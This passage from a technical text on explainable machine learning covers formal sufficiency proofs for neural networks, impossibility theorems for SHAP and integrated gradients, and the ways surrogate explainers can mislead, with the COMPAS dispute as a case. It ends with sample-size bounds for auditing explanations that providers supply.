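On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound, as expected if $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but far below it for very small ones. Measuring precision requires several images that contain exactly the same selected pixels, which is feasible for simple digits but rarely for photographs.

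### Proofs that cover every input

The bounds so far are about averages. A logical explanation is a set of feature values that fixes the predictor's output for every input in a stated region. If $S$ is the set of features, $x$ the input and $R$ the region around it, then $S$ is sufficient when

$$f(x_S;\tilde x_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for all }\tilde x\in R,$$

where the input on the left takes its values from $x$ for the features in $S$ and from $\tilde x$ for the rest. Sufficiency here is a strict yes or no, unlike the scores of the same name. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. Researchers call such minimal sets abductive explanations.

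Suppose a predictor approves anyone who owns property, and also anyone who has both savings and at least three years as a client. An applicant meets all three conditions. To find a minimal explanation, start with all three features and try to release them one at a time:

1. Release property. Savings and years still guarantee approval, so property can go.
2. Release savings. A long-standing client with neither savings nor property would fail, so savings must stay.
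3. Release years. A newer client with savings and no property would fail too, so years must stay.

The result is "savings and years". If we had released years first, it would have been "property" alone. Both explanations are correct and minimal, although one is shorter. A minimal explanation is therefore one reason for the decision, but there may be others, and the order of the checks determines which one the user receives.

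It also doesn't tell a rejected applicant what to change. Someone who meets none of the conditions might be told that having no property and no savings guarantees rejection. This is true, but if they start saving, they will still be rejected because they haven't been a client for long enough.

To prove that some inputs are sufficient for a neural network's prediction, we have to show that the prediction stays the same for every possible value of the others, and there are infinitely many. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a network with three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input $(0,1,1)$, it scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. To test whether the last two inputs are sufficient, we fix them at 1 and let the first vary. One hidden unit computes $2x_1+2x_2+x_3$, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such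 ranges through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2's lowest possible score is above class 1's highest, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the first input is, and the last two inputs are sufficient.

In larger networks, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer and soon overlap, even when no real input changes the class. An exact answer then requires a search, and the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding a minimal explanation also takes one check per feature, or 784 checks for a small picture of a digit.

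Bassan and colleagues reduce the work of checking whether a set of features is sufficient by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges that are certain to contain the original network's scores, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails the check on the smaller network, it may still be sufficient for the original, so the method tries again with a slightly larger network. The explanation shrinks as the network grows, and a user can stop at any point with a valid explanation, although it may include unnecessary features. They also found that heuristic methods, which look for a sufficient set without proof, usually returned sets that were not sufficient.

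Other recent methods allow for checks that are sometimes inconclusive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines explanations relative to what a given verification program can prove, and tests them on image classifiers for digits, traffic signs and the photographs in CIFAR-10. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate ranges and avoids checking features strictly one after another. It reports the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are no longer practical. These explanations are sufficient but may be longer than necessary, and *FAME* includes a way to measure how much longer they could be in the worst case. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so these methods are still far from being usable on large language models.

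Within that range, a logical explanation can show which feature a network uses, which no amount of agreement on ordinary records can do. The bank's network uses years as a client and ignores property. The proof has to cover long-standing clients without property, even if the bank has never had one, so the explanation keeps years as a client and leaves out property.

The same strictness can make explanations longer. If the network predicts erratically on combinations of feature values that never occur, the explanation has to include extra features to exclude them. Builders can avoid this by choosing a smaller region, but if the region is so small that the prediction never changes within it, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation is blank. Like the width in LIME, the region affects the explanation, so the builder has to report it.

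### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot tell you

When a predictor is too large for these proofs, builders often turn to SHAP or integrated gradients. Both have mathematical properties that make them look dependable. They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)].$$

They are also linear, in the sense that if the predictor is a sum of separate functions $f_j(x_j)$, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole predictor. For such a predictor, the two properties together leave only one possible answer:

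$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

This compares the applicant with the average person. People often misread it as a statement about what would happen if the applicant changed. Two credit scores that depend only on income, in thousands of euros, illustrate the mistake.

| Score | Applicant | Attribution for income | Effect of earning more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2 points per thousand | At the mean income | 0 | 2 points per thousand |
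| 60 above an income of 20, otherwise 0; half of people are above | Income of 40 | 60 − 30 = +30 | None |

An attribution of zero for income doesn't mean that income is irrelevant, and a large positive one doesn't mean that more income would help. These are only two examples, and a better way of interpreting attributions might avoid such mistakes.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no reading can do so in general. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours the predictor has when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. For instance, the score might rise with income, or fall. The user receives the attributions for this one applicant and applies any rule, however clever, to decide between the two. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the score falls its specificity, and its worst-case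 chance of being right when the score rises its sensitivity. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Flipping a coin achieves $0.5+0.5$, and always answering "rises" achieves $1+0$, so the attributions are no better than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its present value, with part of the baseline nearby but more than $\delta$ away. Second, the possible predictors must include ones that follow either behaviour near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but a class that contains only linear predictors doesn't, and the methods work for that class.

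The proof constructs two predictors that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution. Take an applicant with an income of 40, in thousands, and let $\delta$ be 5. Suppose half of the people in the baseline earn between 35 and 45, and that this half earns 40 on average. In this range, one predictor's score rises by a point per thousand and the other's falls by the same amount. Both give a score of 60 at an income of 40, so both average 60 over the people in the range.

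We can choose any scores outside the range. If they average 0, the overall average is 30, and both predictors give the applicant an attribution of $60-30=+30$. If they average 60, both attributions are 0. By adjusting these scores, we can produce any attribution for any local behaviour. The user receives the same number from both predictors, so they can't use any rule based on that number to tell the predictors apart.

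The construction works because these methods compare the applicant with people whose features are very different. Shrinking $\delta$ doesn't help, since the predictor's behavior far from the applicant still affects the average. The plain gradient doesn't use a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature for small enough changes. It can fail for larger ones.

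The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether networks trained on real data behave like the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. One is a calculation for predictors of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the attribution at $x=1$ and the slope differ in sign 25% to 50% of the time.

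The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To measure how each network actually behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether someone could tell from the attributions if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

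SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were about small changes and these methods use inputs close to the example. On image data, every method was close to random guessing. The choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients, but neither of the two baselines tested was reliable.

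The experiments used simple rules, such as predicting an increase when the attribution exceeds a threshold. People commonly use attributions this way, but a better rule might have done better on trained networks. The theorem covers the attributions for a single input, so it doesn't contradict Selbæk and Hammer's finding that curves averaged from many SHAP explanations reproduce most of a predictor's outputs. If we explain the applicant at an income of 40 and again at 41, completeness ensures that the total attribution changes by exactly as much as the output, but we could find that change by comparing the two outputs directly.

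Bilodeau and colleagues essentially recommend that the builder define the question precisely and then answer it by querying the predictor. To find out whether a higher income would help, the builder can raise the income and run the predictor again. Raising it from 40 to 41 changes the straight-line score by 2 points and leaves the step score unchanged, which is the right answer in both cases.

Queries have guarantees too, if the predictor can't change too fast. Let $L$ be its maximum rate of change, $\delta$ the range of interest, and $\epsilon$ the smallest change in output that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a test with $n$ random queries never reports an effect where there is none, and detects a real one with probability

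$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, five queries give 92%. For ten features that can all change together, they calculate that over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features. The method is therefore practical for a question about income but not for one about every pixel of an image. It also needs a value for $L$, which black-box access doesn't provide.

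### What black-box access cannot distinguish

If two predictors give the same output for every possible input, an explainer with only black-box access gives them the same explanation, even if their internal computations differ. Even unlimited queries can't distinguish the two, because both return the same answers. This holds for LIME, KernelSHAP, surrogate trees and any future black-box method.

A black-box explainer can be right about what a predictor's output depends on, but it can't establish how the predictor arrived at that output, which is the other part of faithfulness. Suppose two banks' predictors calculate the same score from income and debts, but one also estimates each applicant's religion from their name and then discards the estimate. Because the estimate doesn't affect the score, no query can reveal the difference. This matters when the hidden computation is itself the concern,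 as when a language model represents that someone is testing it but gives the same answer it would have given otherwise.

Access to gradients doesn't show how a network computes its outputs, because the outputs around an input already determine the gradient there. According to *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, made it an axiom that networks with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical attributions, however different their implementations. This axiom is sensible if the aim is to divide credit for an output among the inputs, but learning about the computation requires the activations or the weights.

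In practice the limit is tighter, because no explainer queries every input. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a black-box method can't distinguish two predictors that agree on every input it queries, even if they differ elsewhere. They conclude that such methods can never certify that a predictor judges different groups of people by the same criteria. Random sampling helps, but two predictors that agree on 1,000 random applicants may still treat up to 0.3% of the population differently. LIME and KernelSHAP offer less assurance, because most of their queries describe artificial applicants instead of real ones.

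## How an explanation can match the outputs and misdescribe the decision

Explainers fitted to outputs or attributions can match the predictor closely and still give the wrong reasons, even when they don't develop a private code as selectors do. They usually fail in one of five ways.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature stands in for the one the predictor uses | Fidelity is high on real records and collapses when the two features separate | Change one feature at a time and rerun the predictor |
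| Credit moves between correlated features | The ranking changes when someone retrains the predictor | Retrain several times and compare the attributions |
| The explainer queries inputs that never occur | Attributions depend on how the explainer fills in hidden features | Repeat the fit using only queries close to real records |
| The simplification works only on familiar inputs | Fidelity drops for new groups, places or periods | Hold out whole groups instead of random records |
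| Explainers contradict one another | One prediction gets different top features or opposite signs | Confirm that the explainers measure the same quantity |

### A stand-in for the right feature

Suppose a bank's records contain two yes-or-no flags for each of 1,000 applicants, one for certain postcodes and one for income above a threshold. The flags agree for 950 applicants. The predictor uses only the postcode flag and approves everyone who has it. The surrogate does the same with the income flag. Their outputs match for 950 applicants, so fidelity is 95%.

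If the builder switches every postcode flag and runs both models again, the predictor reverses all 1,000 decisions and the surrogate reverses none. They now agree only on the 50 applicants whose two flags originally differed, so fidelity falls to 5%. Switching the income flags instead would also give 5%, so the fall alone doesn't show which model uses which feature. To find that out, the builder has to look at the predictor by itself, which reverses every decision when the postcode changes and none when the income changes.

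More records fix this failure only if the surrogate has access to the postcode. With 20 records, there is a 36% chance that the flags agree every time, in which case the records can't show which one the model uses. With 1,000, a surrogate that uses the postcode will match the model clearly better than one that uses income, because its fidelity is 100%. But if the bank has left postcodes out of the surrogate's inputs, perhaps because it considers them sensitive, the surrogate will use income even with a million records.

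### The COMPAS dispute

A suspected substitution of this kind led to a long public argument. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely US criminal defendants are to reoffend. Its vendor, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, keeps the calculation secret. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict which of 6,172 defendants had received a medium or high score. Its inputs were race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years.

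The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other factors being equal. The published coefficients show that this percentage fits one type of defendant. For a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no later ones, the regression gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.526}}=17.9\%\ \text{(white)},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.526-0.477}}=25.9\%\ \text{(Black)},$$

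which is a ratio of 1.45. With five prior offences, the probabilities would be 45% and 57%, a ratio of 1.26.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that ProPublica mistook the features its own model used for the features COMPAS used. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can approximate the outputs of a predictor that uses only age and criminal history.

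Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. According to its documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which age counts linearly. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else. These scores should therefore show the effect of age alone. They follow a curve, not the straight line the documentation implies. The score falls by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

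The researchers then subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. The table gives the typical size of the prediction error (root mean square).

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Race barely improved the predictions. Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

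Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect, but its published regression put age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Bands can roughly capture a nonlinear effect, although these put a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same group, so part of the effect of age could still appear as an effect of race. ProPublica's best-known finding comes from simple counting, not from the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

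ProPublica also told readers that race is not one of the questions behind the score. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as a way to adjust for different rates of reoffending, a more modest aim than explaining the algorithm. The main article's claim that ProPublica's test "isolated the effect of race" is the wording most open to Rudin's criticism.

The evidence on the other side has gaps too. Adding race slightly reduced the error for all four models. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that they cannot verify their hypotheses. Outsiders could not settle how many inputs COMPAS has. Rudin and colleagues describe it as based on 137 variables, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the great majority of these play no part in the risk score. A surrogate's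 good fit, with or without race among its inputs, doesn't show whether COMPAS uses race or close substitutes for it.

The regression supports the claim that scores in this county differed by race among defendants who were alike on the recorded factors, but it doesn't show how COMPAS arrives at a score. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would have avoided much of the argument.

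Anyone building an explainer can fit one surrogate with the suspect feature and one without it, and report both. Rudin and colleagues mention a more thorough version by Fisher and others, who considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found those that rely on race the most and the least. If the range is wide, the outputs alone can't show how much COMPAS relies on race. Someone would have to query COMPAS itself, changing one answer at a time, and even that would show only what the score depends on, not how COMPAS computes it.

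### Credit that moves between correlated features

Conditional SHAP values share credit with features that the predictor ignores, and the share grows with the correlation. Let the predictor be $f=x_1$, and suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Revealing $x_2$ alone moves the expected output from 0 to $\rho x_2$. The attributions are then

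$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac12\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\rho x_2.$$

For an applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$ and a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ gets 0.55 of the credit and $x_2$ gets 0.45, although the predictor ignores $x_2$. Treating the features as independent gives all the credit to $x_1$. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree, reports the same effect for a feature that enters a model linearly. Dependence between features is enough to make two explanations differ, even if the features don't interact.

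Retraining the predictor can also shift credit from one feature to another. If two features carry nearly the same information, the predictor may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after the next, with equal accuracy. Each explanation may be correct for its own predictor.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated features can avoid this problem. Their work is a preprint by independent researchers. It concerns rankings of features by overall importance, and defines three properties:

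- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Suppose a complete, stable ranking puts income above postcode, and the two are correlated. Because the ranking is stable, it still puts income first for a model that relies more on postcode, so it isn't faithful to that model. A ranking that puts postcode first is likewise unfaithful to a model that relies more on income.

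The argument depends on whether its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption for random training procedures that treat the correlated features alike, on data where swapping the two features would change nothing. Two equally noisy measurements of the same quantity might meet this condition, and two retrained models would then rank them in opposite orders half the time. Income and postcode are not interchangeable, so the same one might rank higher in every run. The preprint's exceptions are uncorrelated features, procedures that always produce the same model, and procedures with a built-in preference for some features. Caraker and colleagues checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, software that verifies each logical step, but this cannot confirm that the assumptions describe real training.

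Stability is also a demanding requirement. A bank that explains its one deployed predictor doesn't need a ranking that also fits other predictors, and the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for that one.

As for how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public data sets and think the true share is higher. Their remedy, called DASH, averages SHAP values over many retrained models and accepts ties. If the average gap between two features' attributions is $\Delta$, and the gap varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, they recommend at least

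$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, that means 44 models. If the average is roughly normal, it will then put the pair in the right order about 95% of the time.

The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the deployed predictor does. If that predictor uses only the postcode, reporting a tie between postcode and income gives rejected applicants the wrong reason. DASH is therefore suitable for studying which features matter in general, but not for explaining an individual decision. A better explainer can't stop credit from shifting between the two features across runs, because the predictors themselves differ. More training data may help, if the two features disagree often enough for every run to settle on the same one.

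### Queries about people who don't exist

LIME, KernelSHAP and partial dependence plots can all query the predictor on combinations of features that never occur, such as the long-standing clients without property. The predictor's outputs for these combinations are arbitrary, but the methods still use them as evidence.

Imagine that the postcode and income flags agree for every applicant, and that half of the applicants have both. The predictor outputs 1 for people with both flags and 0 for people with neither. Let $u$ be its output for someone with only the postcode flag, and $w$ its output for someone with only the income flag. No such people exist, so training did nothing to fix these two values. If SHAP fills in hidden features from other records, an applicant with both flags receives

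$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\frac14+\frac{u-w}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{income}}=\frac14-\frac{u-w}{4}.$$

| $u$ | $w$ | Attribution for postcode | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

These four predictors give every real applicant the same output. Yet the explanation attributes that output to postcode alone, both features equally, or income alone, depending on the predictor, and in the last row income seems to count against the applicant. The attributions are correct for each predictor as a mathematical function, but they depend on outputs that no applicant will ever receive.

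Such queries can be frequent even when the combinations do occur. In the earlier example, the flags differ for 5% of applicants. If each flag is set for half of the applicants, an explainer that draws the flags independently will generate differing flags in 50% of its queries.

Dependence between features affects real data too. Summed partial dependence curves would be the best possible explanation if features were independent, but other explanations beat them in 48% of cases on Selbæk and Hammer's real data sets.

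More records from the same population don't help, because they lack the same combinations. Conditional values avoid impossible people but bring back the shared credit, so builders should run both versions to see how much the choice matters.

Another approach is to train the predictor on incomplete inputs, so that it learns what a missing value means. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. During training, the model learns to restore words hidden behind a mask symbol, so it has already seen masked words when an explainer later uses masks to remove words and measure their effect. In the developer's own comparison, its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The method does not help with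 a predictor already in service. It also prepares the model only for masks, so an explainer that replaces a word with a different one can still create a sentence unlike any in the training data.

### Simplifications that break on new inputs

A simplified model can match the original closely on familiar inputs because the details it leaves out rarely matter there. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small language models trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier.

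Such a model finds the matching bracket by comparing vectors called queries and keys, which determine how much each position attends to the others. Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most across a sample of training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalized.

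Another simplification made the model attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original well on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The researchers then trained larger models to predict the next character of Java code, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified the attention heads, the units that make these comparisons, one at a time. For one head, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to copy words from earlier in the code, a task that needs precise information. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and there was none for Java code with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

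A likely cause is that the features that vary most are not always those that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that computes one easy and one hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

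These experiments simplified the insides of small models and did not fit surrogates to outputs, so the figures don't apply to a bank's decision tree. But the same thing can happen with a small tree if the rare groups it doesn't account for become common. A surrogate that relies on a stand-in feature has the same weakness. If the bank opens in a city where the postcode and income flags agree for only 70% of applicants, the surrogate's fidelity drops from 95% to 70%, although neither model has changed.

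A random test set drawn from the old applicants can't show how well the surrogate will match the model in a new place. Leaving out one branch or year at a time, fitting the surrogate to the rest and testing it on the omitted part gives a better idea. Data from the new conditions should reduce the problem, but Friedman and colleagues warn that a simplification may still miss features that the model represents only weakly. Capturing those features requires a more complex surrogate, which is harder to read.

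### When explainers contradict one another

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Their main concerns were that methods picked different top features (21 people), gave features opposite signs (19) or ranked the top features differently (18). All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

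The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images, using enough samples that more would hardly have changed the explanations. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions.

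Some of the measures overstate agreement. Krishna and colleagues counted how many of their top five features two methods shared, but the COMPAS records had only seven features. Two random rankings would therefore share 71% of their top five on average, and always at least 60%.

Much of the disagreement was predictable. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This fits what the methods measure, since the first pair measures the effect of small changes to a feature and the second measures the effect of its whole value. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

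In a second study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations and chose which one to rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with the participant's intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the predictor, and people who rely on intuition will tend to choose the more plausible explanation. Of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% refers to 12 of these 14 people, so it is a rough estimate.

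The problem persists in newer measurements. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to one fixed neural network that detects attacks on computer networks, and found a rank correlation of −0.137 between their attributions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared different predictors that made the same predictions. Across 24 data sets, models of the same type received similar attributions, but tree-based and linear models often received different ones. These differences may be correct, since two predictors can reach the same answer from different features.

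*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline and the same way of changing the input. Its advice to compare settings first fits into a longer sequence of checks:

1. Run the same explainer on the same predictor with new random seeds. If the explanation changes, the cause is sampling noise, which more samples will reduce.
2. Check that both explainers describe the same output, divide the input into the same features, and use the same baseline and neighbourhood width. If they don't, they answer different questions, and the builder should keep the one that answers the user's question.
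3. If they still disagree, change the disputed feature by the amount that matters to the user, and run the predictor again. The result shows which explanation is right about that change.
4. If the explanation changes only when someone retrains the predictor, explain the deployed version and repeat the work after each update.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reduces disagreement between explainers by making their agreement part of the predictor's training objective, so a builder can control how much they differ. This changes the predictor, and two explainers that agree may both be wrong. In the network-intrusion study, two gradient-based methods that shared a rule for choosing the baseline had rank correlations above 0.91 on all three data sets. The study does not treat this agreement as an independent check that either is correct, because a badly chosen baseline would distort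 both explanations in the same way.

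## Checking explanations supplied by someone else

A builder who tests an explainer can query the predictor freely and wants to know the truth. But applicants, campaign groups and regulators often have only the predictions and explanations that a provider sends them, and the provider may have reasons to mislead. For example, a company that screens job applications benefits if its explanations make the hiring look fair. Earlier research has shown that providers can deliberately produce misleading explanations.

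### What a group of applicants can check

People who have received decisions can pool them and check whether each explanation fits the other people's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many cases this takes.

Here, an explanation for an input $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ that contains $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should give the predictor's class throughout the region. In "We reject applicants under 30 with less than €500 in savings", for example, the limits on age and savings define the region, and the rule is "reject". Anchors produces explanations of this form. LIME and gradient methods fit the definition more loosely, since they give a weighted sum that holds in some unstated neighbourhood of the input.

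With $f$ the predictor and $D$ the population, three quantities describe the explanations:

$$\text{local loss: }L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim D}\big[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big],$$
$$\text{explainability loss: }L_\gamma=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[L(x)\ge\gamma\big],\qquad \text{locality: }\lambda=\inf_x\Pr_{x'\sim D}\big[x'\in R_x\big].$$

Local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong. If the bank approves 8% of applicants under 30 with less than €500, the rule above has a local loss of 0.08. Explainability loss is the share of explanations whose local loss reaches a threshold $\gamma$ that the auditor chooses. Locality is the share of the population in the smallest region, so a low value means at least one explanation covers very few people.

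The threshold distinguishes between cases that have the same average loss. Suppose that every rule from provider A is wrong for 10% of the people it covers. Provider B gives perfect rules to 90% of applicants, and gives each of the other 10% a rule that is wrong for everyone else it covers. The average local loss is 0.1 for both providers. With $\gamma=0.2$, the explainability loss is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

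The auditor receives $n$ random inputs with their predictions and explanations, and has to produce an estimate $A$ that satisfies

$$L_{\gamma(1+\epsilon_1)}-\epsilon_2\;\le\;A\;\le\;L_{\gamma(1-\epsilon_1)}+\epsilon_2.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_1$ forgives mistakes about explanations close to the threshold, and $\epsilon_2$ allows a small error in the final share.

### How many cases an audit needs

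Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's own method splits the sample in two and checks the explanations in one half against the people in the other. They prove that it succeeds with high probability once the sample size reaches

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac1{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Measuring one rule's local loss to within $\gamma\epsilon_1$ takes about $1/(\gamma\epsilon_1)^2$ people inside its region. Only a share $\lambda$ of the sample may fall there, so the auditor has to divide by $\lambda$. With $\gamma=0.2$, $\epsilon_1=0.25$ and $\epsilon_2=0.05$, the formula gives about 4,400 cases if every region holds at least a tenth of the population, and about 400,000 if the smallest holds one person in a thousand.

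A lower bound shows that no cleverer method can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$. It assumes that both tolerances are below $1/48$, that $\gamma$ is below $1/3$ and that $\lambda$ is below $\epsilon_2^2$. It also excludes populations concentrated on isolated points. Then for every auditing method there is a predictor, and an explainer with locality $\lambda$, for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least $1/3$ whenever

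$$n\;\le\;\frac{c_0}{\epsilon}\Big(\frac1\lambda\Big)^{1-c_1\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two tolerances, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed positive constants. For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so regions a tenth of the size require nearly ten times as many cases. The proof uses the simplest possible explainer, in which each region is a box and everyone inside it gets the same class. Some providers will be easier to audit than this, but an auditor who doesn't know the predictor can't rely on that.

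To see how large the numbers get, take inputs with 30 features, spread evenly over a 30-dimensional cube. A region half as wide as the cube in each dimension sounds generous, but it holds only

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{30}=\frac1{1{,}073{,}741{,}824}$$

of the population, or one input in about 1.07 billion. If a million applicants pooled their explanations, only about 930 of the explanations would cover even one other applicant. On average, fewer than one would cover two others.

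The auditor could learn from those 930 single checks that the rules are wrong about 10% of the time, but the results would look the same for provider A and provider B. To tell the providers apart, the auditor needs several people in the same region. With the tolerances used above, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's method would require about 430 billion cases. With both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in their impossibility proof rule out only audits of up to about 78,000 cases.

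The problem is less severe for many real explanations than it is in the cube. Real features are usually correlated, so people cluster in a small part of the space and a region can hold many more of them. Also, a rule that restricts only two of the 30 features to half their range would cover a quarter of the cube. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that groups can audit Anchors on tables with few features. They expect images to be much harder, because an explanation of one photograph gives little information about any other natural photograph.

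Honest providers can face the same problem, since a rule may have to be very local to be accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly equal radius, and the predictor gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. When an explanation applies a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $d=30$, that is one input in 69 trillion.

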